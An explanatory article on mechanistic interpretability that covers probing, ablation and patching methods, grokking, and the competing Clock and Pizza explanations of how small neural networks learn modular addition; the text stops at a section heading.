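# Neural networks whose algorithms proved messier than the first clean explanation

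## What it means to explain how a network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to the right ones. People choose the network's layout and the data, but nobody writes the procedure that training produces, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. A mechanistic explanation is a step-by-step account of how a trained network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input) turn that input into an output.

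Several well-known explanations of how a network computes described a tidy algorithm, but later work on the same or closely related networks found algorithms that were more varied or less familiar.

### The parts of a small network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a network with a single hidden layer that multiplies permutations (reorderings) of five or six objects. Its input is a pair of symbols, one for each permutation. The network looks up each symbol's embedding, which is a vector, joins the two vectors end to end, and multiplies the result by a weight matrix to get one number for each hidden neuron. Each neuron then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network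 outputs the answer with the highest logit.

The ReLU step lets small groups of neurons compute functions that no single weighted sum can. For example, two neurons can compute an absolute value, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Without the ReLU, the matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and every logit would be the sum of one term that depends on the first symbol and one that depends on the second, so the symbols could not interact.

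Transformers, the design behind today's language models, add attention to this. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or abstract symbols) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position. Each layer adds to this vector rather than overwriting it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the layer first computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and then passes on h′ + MLP(h′). The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons like the hidden layer above, applied to each position separately.

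Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. The match between a query and a key sets a weight, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. Weights and values both depend on the input, so a head in effect multiplies one function of the input by another, which a ReLU layer can only approximate. Because heads and neurons all add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can split a logit, at least approximately, into their separate contributions. A circuit is a subset of these heads and neurons that carries out a given task.

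### One function, two algorithms

A function assigns an output to each input, and an algorithm is a procedure for computing that output. For example, multiplication modulo 7 gives the remainder after the product is divided by 7. One way to multiply 2 by 6 is to compute 12 and take the remainder, 5. Another way uses the fact that every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3. Since 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, one can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the remainder of 3⁵, which is also 5. The two procedures give the same answer for all 36 pairs of numbers from 1 to 6, so checking the answers cannot show which one was used.

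The equivalence matters for these networks because researchers usually give them numbers as arbitrary symbols with no order or size. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, point out that multiplication modulo a prime p (leaving out zero) is then the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Any arithmetic structure in such a network therefore comes from training, and it can differ between networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks trained on the same sums modulo 59 added by different geometric procedures, two of which they named the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

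### Probes, ablation, patching and faithfulness scores

To tell algorithms apart, then, researchers have to open the network, and a few tools recur.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, using a weighted sum and a cut-off. The idea goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). If a probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the property. But Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its success does not show that later layers use the information. Some probes also succeed by memorizing, so researchers usually check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that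 the activations encode the property. Linear probes tend to pass this check, while more flexible ones often fail it.

A poor probe score is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a network trained on the board game Othello, where probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99 percent. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions, or linear subspaces, of activation space. The survey lists several counterexamples to the strictest form of the hypothesis, in which each concept has a single direction. One is days of the week, which some language models place on a circle.

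Ablation is the removal of a part to see what depends on it. The crude way is to set the part's activation to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, so the damage may come more from the unusual value than from the loss of the part. Many researchers therefore substitute the part's average activation over many inputs, which deletes the information that varies across those inputs and keeps what is constant (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). Ablation can also understate a part's importance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which contribute little until researchers remove the heads that normally perform the function. In one study, the backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

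Activation patching is more targeted than ablation, because it replaces an activation with the one that the same part has on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one layer's output replaced by the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the layer's output carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so patching leaves those undisturbed, while ablation might disrupt them. What the procedure can locate depends on the choice of prompts. If the researcher used an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead of the Louvre prompt, it would locate where the model represents the language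 of the text.

Restoring a component can leave a network's output unchanged even when that component belongs to the circuit. Suppose the answer requires two components together, A and B, and the researcher runs the network on an altered prompt that disturbs both. Restoring A alone changes nothing, because B is still wrong. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, is therefore too quick to treat an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda advise running the experiment in the other direction as well. Corrupting A in an otherwise normal run breaks the answer, which shows that A is necessary.

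Faithfulness is the degree to which a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces the behaviour of the full network. Researchers usually measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit. The circuit that Miller and colleagues examined most closely sits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is a ratio:

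faithfulness = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John" in the ablated network) / (the same difference in the full network) × 100

The team that proposed the circuit reported a faithfulness score of 87 percent. Miller and colleagues recomputed the score under other reasonable choices, such as cutting individual connections instead of whole heads, or replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of with averages. Some variants scored above 100 percent and others below zero. The variant closest to the team's original claim, which cut individual connections at the specified word positions, gave a median well over 100 percent. Scores for individual sentences varied far more, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a reasonable average can hide large errors in both directions. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed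 and how large the circuit is, since the whole network, treated as its own circuit, would score 100 percent without explaining anything.

### Grokking

Many of the networks in the cases come from one line of experiments. Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the tables of mathematical operations, among them addition and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations of five objects. They trained on a random part of each table and tested on the rest. In their best-known run, on division with half of the table for training, accuracy on the training entries came close to 100 percent in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to 100 percent only towards a million. Power and colleagues used the term grokking for this sudden generalization long after the network has memorized its training set.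 Before the jump the network behaves like a lookup table, but afterwards it must contain something more, because a lookup table has no entry for a pair left out of training.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the settings. Power and colleagues ran the division experiment without weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, to show how late generalization can begin. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed, compared with most other adjustments. When the networks trained on more of the table, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the allotted steps, even when they trained on 95 percent of the table.

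Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of data where it first appeared. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons. A delayed jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned any particular algorithm.

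Interpretability researchers chose these networks mostly for convenience. Addition modulo 97 has only 9,409 possible questions, so a researcher can check every one, and the mathematics is fully known. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had grokked completely, because such networks have often formed clean circuits that are easier to interpret. This is a sensible way to begin, but it biases the sample toward networks that should be the easiest to explain. Finding a clean algorithm in one of them is therefore weak evidence about large language models, while finding a messy one is rather surprising.

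### Tidy and messy

One explanation is messier than another if it needs more separate parts, needs more exceptions, or differs from one network to the next. An explanation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

By one test, an explanation is messier the more parts it has. A lookup table for addition modulo 59 needs 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries, while the rule "add, and subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more" gives the same answers in one line. In a network, the parts are neurons, attention heads or the partial rules they follow. A "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple partial rule and together raise the score of the right answer, is messy by this test. The count depends on how finely the network is described, since ten neurons that do one job can count as ten parts or as one, and some disputes over particular networks depend on which count is used.

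Explanations differ in their number of exceptions, the inputs on which they predict the wrong thing or need an extra clause. The lookup table is bulky but has none. The GPT-2 circuit has few parts and does well on average, but it is wrong about many individual sentences.

*Variation between networks.* Researchers can train again, from different random starting weights or with a slightly different layout, and see whether the same explanation holds. Barez and colleagues ask for a related check, in which researchers run an interpretability method with several random seeds to see whether it finds the same features or circuits. Two networks trained on the same task may each have a short explanation without exceptions, and the two explanations may still differ. In that case, describing what training on the task produces is messier than describing either network alone.

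An explanation need not describe a familiar algorithm. Multiplying by adding exponents looks strange to anyone who learned multiplication at school, but it is one rule that covers all 36 cases. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may rely on concepts people have no word for. An explanation that uses such concepts could be short and exact but still take a long time to find, particularly if researchers start by looking for an algorithm they already know.

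### First accounts and later evidence

Typically, a team studies a trained network, forms a hypothesis about its algorithm, and finds that the hypothesis fits the evidence from the tools above. Then someone trains a slightly different network, or ablates single neurons where the first team ablated whole layers, and gets a result that the first account did not predict. That account may still hold for the network the team studied but fail for similar ones, or it may describe one pathway correctly and miss the others, which Barez and colleagues list as a persistent weakness of mechanistic explanations. Sometimes researchers disagree even when the evidence hardly changes. Stander and colleagues recreated an earlier team's permutation experiment exactly and came to a different conclusion about what the networks were doing.

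The second explanation can be challenged just as the first was. For both modular addition and arithmetic in language models, later researchers re-examined the messier explanation and argued that a simpler one fits the evidence.

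## Varying the training setup: Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had grokked the addition of two numbers modulo 113, and described an algorithm that works like a clock face. Their explanation was detailed, and the network kept working when they removed almost everything the explanation left out. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm when they trained similar networks with a restricted form of attention.

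### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda and colleagues gave their network three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and read the answer at the position of the equals sign. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, fitted those pairs early, and generalized to the rest after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

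The algorithm they propose places the numbers on a circle. The number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p. The integer k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. For each frequency it uses, the network does the following:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into the coordinates of two points on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
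2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the point at the summed angle:
   - cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
   - sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.

In this procedure, called the Clock algorithm, the score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. Step 3 is only a weighted sum, since cos wc and sin wc are constants that the weights can store. Step 2 is harder, because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b.

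One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the right answer would win by only a tiny margin. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it from the right answer. An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores high at both frequencies, but it scores −0.65 at k = 52. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

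The circles are visible in the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves, to the embedding matrix and found sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. The matrix that maps neurons to logits consists almost entirely of waves at five of those six. Approximating it with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, leaves a remainder with less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm (its overall size). Projections of the neurons' activations onto these ten directions matched cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), which explained 93 to 98 percent of their variance. A weighted sum of the scores from step 3 explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits.

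The ablations also support the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (the network's error, where lower is better) significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, and deleting those ten while keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. The full network's loss is only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the improvements reflect greater confidence in answers that were already correct. Still, ten directions out of 512 are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, so the explanation misses very little at the output end.

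Knowing the algorithm also allowed Nanda and colleagues to watch it form. During training they tracked two additional versions of the loss, one using only the five frequencies and one with those five removed. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400 it gradually built the circle algorithm, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorization. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularization (a penalty or disturbance during training that discourages overfitting), whereas the division network that Power and colleagues trained for far longer did.

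### Where the first account is thin

Part of the multiplication in step 2 takes place in the attention heads. From the equals sign, a head attends to a with some weight A and to b with weight 1 − A, and pays almost no attention to the equals sign itself. Nanda and colleagues found that A is close to ½ + f(a) − f(b), where f is a wave at a single frequency. If v(a) and v(b) are what the head copies from each position, its output is:

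A · v(a) + (1 − A) · v(b) = ½ (v(a) + v(b)) + (f(a) − f(b)) · (v(a) − v(b))

Expanding the last term gives f(a) · v(b) and f(b) · v(a), which are products of a wave in a and a wave in b, as step 2 requires.

However, only two of the four heads form these products, one at k = 35 and the other at k = 52. The remaining two heads copy the same thing with opposite attention weights, so the products cancel and their outputs add up to v(a) + v(b), the plain sum of the two circle points, at all five frequencies. So for k = 14, 41 and 42, the neurons apparently receive little more than that sum, and the ReLU has to do the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues show that the neurons' activations contain the products by fitting a quadratic polynomial in waves to each neuron, but they do not derive from the weights how a ReLU neuron produces one. A polynomial at a single frequency explains more than 85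 percent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. When the researchers replaced neurons with their polynomials, they left the other 79 unchanged.

The account is less certain for other networks. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, which varied between networks. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers, and concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalized used some variant of the algorithm. The formula explained less of the variance in the logits for several of these networks, with 84 to 92 percent for two-layer transformers and 63.9 percent for one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs. That last network's neurons still matched the waves in a + b at 94 percent, so its missing variance may have another cause.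 The embeddings of networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were not concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had no competing formula, so they could not check whether another algorithm would better explain the networks with poorer fits.

### Averaging points inside the circle

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs. In Model A, they fixed every attention weight at the same constant, so the heads could only add the two inputs' vectors. Model B had ordinary attention. Both models learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. Their evidence indicates that Model A uses the Pizza algorithm and Model B uses the Clock algorithm, although the two labels are swapped in one sentence of their paper.

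With constant attention, the product term in the head's output disappears and only the average of the two points is left. Two school identities show where that average lies:

- cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2)
- sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · sin((x + y)/2)

With x = wa and y = wb, halving both lines gives the midpoint of the two circle points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

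The part in brackets is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The factor in front depends only on the difference between the inputs. It pulls the midpoint towards the centre and, when negative, moves it to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closest to each line form a pair of opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm. The network adds by finding which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

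To turn the slice into an answer, it has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity about sides, because half a turn doubles to a full turn. Exact doubling would need multiplication, but for any angle t, the difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (never off by more than about 0.17), and a ReLU layer can compute absolute values. The same trick with the axes rotated by 45 degrees gives sin 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), the network can thus compute:

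- |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b)
- (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin w(a + b)

These are the Clock's coordinates from step 2, except that both carry an extra factor. The output matrices can then proceed exactly as in step 3. The logits for a candidate c at one frequency are:

- Clock: cos w(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues prove that a factor like this is hard to avoid, because any symmetric weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y equals cos((x − y)/2) times some function of x + y. They therefore define the Pizza algorithm by this pattern in the logits, and allow that neurons can produce it in different ways.

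For example, each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so in the sum 8 + 6, the 8 is at 240 degrees and the 6 is at 180 degrees.

The Clock adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. In coordinates, 8 is at (−0.5, −0.866) and 6 is at (−1, 0), and the formulas in step 2 give (0.5, 0.866), the point at 60 degrees.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points to get (−0.75, −0.433), which has length 0.866 and lies at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, the same as 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30 degrees, on the same line through the center but on the opposite side, and 1 + 1 also gives 2. Using absolute values instead of exact doubling gives the point (0.317, 0.612), which lies at about 63 degrees, so the nearest hour is still 2.

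For 8 + 2, the Clock adds 240 and 60 degrees to get 300 degrees, or 10 o'clock. But 8 and 2 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which belongs to every slice. The Pizza's logits are therefore zero for all twelve answers. It fails in the same way on 9 + 3 and 7 + 1, although the three sums have different answers.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs come close. The worst midpoints on a single circle have a length of about 0.03, so a little noise can change the answer. Using several circles helps because different pairs are nearly opposite on each. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Inputs that differ by 10 nearly cancel on the circle with frequency 3, but their midpoint on the circle with frequency 17 has a length of 0.93.

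### Telling the two algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues worked mostly from the logits, using tests on which the two formulas make different predictions.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input embeddings. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. The Clock's formula multiplies them together, so the effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues computed the logit's gradient with respect to each embedding for 100 random combinations of a, b and c, and averaged the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B 33.36 percent.

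Model A's gradient symmetry is weak evidence of what it learned. Constant attention passes on almost nothing except the sum of the two embeddings, so any procedure Model A could learn would have nearly symmetric gradients. The measure is more informative for networks with ordinary attention, where symmetric gradients mean the network is probably not multiplying its inputs as the Clock does. Zhong and colleagues use the measure mainly to rule out the Clock.

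The Pizza's extra factor makes the logit of the right answer depend on how far apart the inputs are, while the Clock's logit does not. Zhong and colleagues measure this with a metric called *distance irrelevance*. They group all input pairs by their difference a − b, compute the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group, average over the groups, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if it has no influence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard this metric as the decisive test for the Pizza. Their typical Pizza networks score between 0 and 0.4, although they use 0.6 as the cut-off to sort networks automatically.

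Distance irrelevance describes a network's output, however, and different internal computations could produce the same output. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) applied the measure in *Grokking Can Be Steered* to networks of plain ReLU layers that add modulo 31. The score was about 0.98 under every training method they tested that led to grokking, and they conclude that these networks do not use the Pizza algorithm. The networks have no attention, so any multiplication they perform must come from the ReLU layers. The effective number of neurons involved ranged from about 120 to about 254 out of 256 depending on the training method, so one algorithm can involve very different numbers of neurons.

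Zhong and colleagues restricted Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared the resulting logits with the Clock and Pizza formulas over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. For each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

The 75 percent is roughly what one should expect from a Pizza, so it isn't partial support for the Clock. The two formulas share the factor cos w(a + b − c), and the Pizza's extra factor averages 2/π while its square averages ½. If a network followed the Pizza formula perfectly, the Clock formula would still explain (2/π)² ÷ ½, or about 81 percent, of the variance in its logits. The 95 percent that Nanda and colleagues report for their main network is well above 81 percent, which is good evidence that its logits were not those of a pure Pizza. The 84 percent they found for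 one two-layer transformer is much weaker evidence.

With a single circle isolated, Model A answered 32.8 percent of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, where the Pizza formula predicts low accuracy. With its six leading principal components (the directions along which the embeddings vary most), which form three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4 percent. Model B reached 100 percent with six components, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b. So Model A runs several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and each compensates for errors in the others. The paper also reports 99.7 percent for Model A's three main circles and does not explain the discrepancy. Model B's correct logits after isolation varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but reads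 out the answer imperfectly.

### Accompanying pizzas

Model A's embeddings contained three more circles, each at twice the frequency of one of the main ones. Doubling the frequency moves opposite points to the same place. On the clock face, doubling the angles moves 2 from 60 degrees to 120, and 8 from 240 degrees to 480, which is also 120. Their midpoint is then on the rim, where it is easiest to read.

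Zhong and colleagues call such a circle an accompanying pizza. Its midpoint already lies on the line at the full summed angle w(a + b), so the network does not need to double anything. The logit is:

−cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c)

For 8 + 2 the first factor, including the minus sign, is +1, and the score is highest at c = 10, the right answer. For 8 + 8 the factor is −1, which lowers the right answer's score. An accompanying pizza helps most on the pairs its partner fails on, but it must have less weight than its partner, or it would cause errors on the easy pairs. The formula explained about 97 percent of the variance in the logits of each isolated accompanying circle.

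The accompanying circles added little to the finished network's accuracy. All six circles together gave 100 percent accuracy, the three main ones alone gave 99.7 percent, and the three accompanying ones alone gave 16.7 percent. The accompanying circles may have mattered more earlier in training. In a network with constant attention that had trained for 600 epochs, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that accompanying pizzas form early to repair the main ones and that weight decay later shrinks their contribution. This conjecture rests on a few snapshots, but it would explain why a trained network contains visible structure that it hardly uses.

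Zhong and colleagues also examined a Pizza algorithm in a network with no attention and two hidden layers. Each intermediate unit contributed to only one circle, and 44 units contributed to the first. When they numerically evaluated the function computed by those 44 units at points on the unit circle, the result almost exactly followed a cosine at twice the input angle. Together, the units therefore double angles much more smoothly than the simple difference of two absolute values does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that such checks treat the ReLU layer as a black box and leave unexplained how it doubles the frequency.

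### The boundary between Clock and Pizza

Models A and B are two extremes, and a single pair of networks cannot show what makes training settle on one algorithm or the other. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a dial, the attention rate α, which mixes ordinary attention with constant attention:

M′ = α · M + (1 − α) · J

Here M is the attention matrix that the network computes and J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network is an ordinary transformer like Model B, and at α = 0 it is Model A. They trained many one-layer networks with random values of α, first at width 128 (the length of the vector at each position) and then at widths from 32 to 512. They kept the runs that reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out pairs and scored them by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

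At width 128, the networks showed a clear transition from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate α increased. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate, and the boundary was almost a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width. The researchers' explanation is that the Clock needs attention to multiply, while the Pizza needs only linear layers and absolute values. Extra width makes the linear layers more capable, but each attention weight is still a single number, so a wide network benefits less from attention. This explanation fits the trend, but they did not test it separately.

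If width favours the Pizza, a wide enough transformer should sometimes learn it even with ordinary attention. The researchers tested this prediction by training networks of width 1,024 at α = 1. After several tries, they got one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which is a Pizza by both measures. Constant attention makes the Pizza likely, but a standard transformer can learn it too. One algorithm can also replace the other during training. In a network with full attention, Pizza-like logits appeared early and gradually faded.

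Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different activation function, with separate embeddings for the first and second number, and with an equals sign, as in the network Nanda and colleagues studied. Both algorithms and the transition between them appeared each time. Some networks near the boundary fit neither description well, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) dispute that there are two algorithms, and argue that both kinds of network implement a single one.

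### Networks without circles

Most of the networks in these experiments are missing from the plots of the boundary. Both formulas assume that the embeddings lie on circles, so Zhong and colleagues filtered out every network whose embeddings did not. Only 34.31 percent of the one-layer transformers passed, and the share was smaller for deeper ones, at 9.95 percent with two layers, 11.55 percent with three and 6.08 percent with four. All of the networks, including those filtered out, had reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

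The filter computes how much of each of the embeddings' four leading principal components a single wave accounts for, and requires an average of at least 99.5 percent. A network with two equally strong circles could fail if the analysis mixed their waves in one component, so the share of networks that rely on circles in some way is probably higher than 34 percent. But some of the excluded networks looked quite different. In one, the leading component put the numbers along a straight line once the researchers had reordered them. In another, the first three components traced a looping curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for future study, so the evidence for the Clock and the Pizza does not show how the excluded networks add.

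Small choices in the layout affected this too. Zhong and colleagues trained several networks without attention, feeding the first layer either the sum of the two embeddings or the two vectors joined end to end. Among networks with one hidden layer, those that joined the vectors more often had non-circular embeddings, and their distance irrelevance was generally very high. Adding separate embeddings for the two inputs did not reproduce the difference, so the joining seems to cause it.

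## Comparing hundreds of trained networks: whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues distinguished Clock networks from Pizza networks mostly by their logits and gradients, and learned what the ReLU layer did by running inputs through it. Later researchers studied the neurons themselves. One team worked out how a Pizza network's neurons double an angle, and another then argued in two papers that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm.

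### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with constant attention to add modulo 59, the setting of Model A. Each neuron receives only the midpoint of the two circle points, which has length r = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The ReLU layer has to double the midpoint's angle, which is either w(a + b)/2 or half a turn from that.

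The network they examined most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and nearly every one of its 512 neurons works at just one of them. A neuron also has a phase φ, an angle that sets which direction of the midpoint excites it. It does the following:

1. It receives r · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).
2. It applies the ReLU, so a negative input becomes zero.
3. It adds the result to the logit of each candidate c, with weight cos(wc + 2φ).

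The 2φ in step 3 is the important detail. For frequency 12, the output phases match twice the input phases with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.99, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

An example with six neurons, with phases of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, shows why this works. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 8 + 6 has length 0.866 and lies at 210 degrees. Only the neurons at 120 and 180 degrees receive a positive input, and both get 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75. Their weights for 2 o'clock are cos 300° and cos 420°, both 0.5, so its score is 0.75. One o'clock and 3 o'clock score 0.65 each and every other hour scores less, so the answer is 2.

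With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over all phases, which has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos w(a + b − c), with φ running from −π to π

The ReLU makes this possible by cutting off the lower half of a wave. The remaining humps are a sum of several waves, including one at twice the original frequency. The output weights pick out the double-frequency wave, and the others cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Multiplying the integral by the midpoint's length r gives the Pizza's logits.

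Yip and colleagues therefore describe the layer as doing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of rectangles. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle. Its phase determines the rectangle's position along the curve, its activation and output weight determine the height, and the overall size of its weights determines the width.

### A bound on the error

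The rectangles only approximate the area, and Yip and colleagues calculated a limit on the error. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. The limit is the sum of these worst cases, plus a term for output phases that are not exactly 2φ. It does not depend on a, b or c, so the same limit holds for all inputs.

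They state the error relative to the size of the integral. An upper limit of 1 or more would be worthless, since guessing zero every time would do as well. Their limits for the four frequencies range from 0.48 to 0.70. The error they measured by trying every case was only 0.03 to 0.05.

The looser figures are evidence of understanding because they take little computation. Treating the layer as a black box means running all 3,481 input pairs through all 512 neurons, while computing the limit takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. A calculation that short can guarantee something useful about every input only if it relies on real structure in the weights. This is the idea behind compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee its performance in less time than testing every input would take.

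Yip and colleagues say their limits are far above the true error because they do not fully understand the integration. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and neighbouring errors partly cancel, but the researchers found no quick way to calculate by how much. The limits also cover only the main part of what the ReLU layer computes, and there is not yet a guarantee for the whole network.

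The explanation also fits some networks better than others, even when they share the same architecture and task. Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output. In 78 of those 100, the output phase was also close to twice the input phase at every main frequency. The full pattern therefore appears clearly in about half of the networks and less cleanly in the rest.

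### A Pizza network with the Clock's logits

Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in their main network's logits and the Pizza formula 86 percent, even though the network's constant attention should produce Pizza logits.

The reason is a weaker second wave in the neurons. In about 84 percent of neurons across the networks, the second-strongest frequency is double the main one, like the accompanying pizzas that Zhong and colleagues found. This wave adds the same correction to the logits, proportional to −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c). When the researchers kept only the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula 85 percent.

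The correction does not need to be large. If the extra term has 0.37 times the weight of the main one, the factor in front of cos w(a + b − c) varies between 0.37 and 0.71 instead of between 0 and 1. The Clock formula would then explain about 98 percent of the variance and the Pizza formula about 86 percent, as measured.

The 95 percent fit that Nanda and colleagues reported for the Clock formula in 2023 cannot rule out a Pizza with accompanying circles, because a network that only adds its two inputs can produce logits almost exactly like the Clock's.

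### One wave in a and one in b

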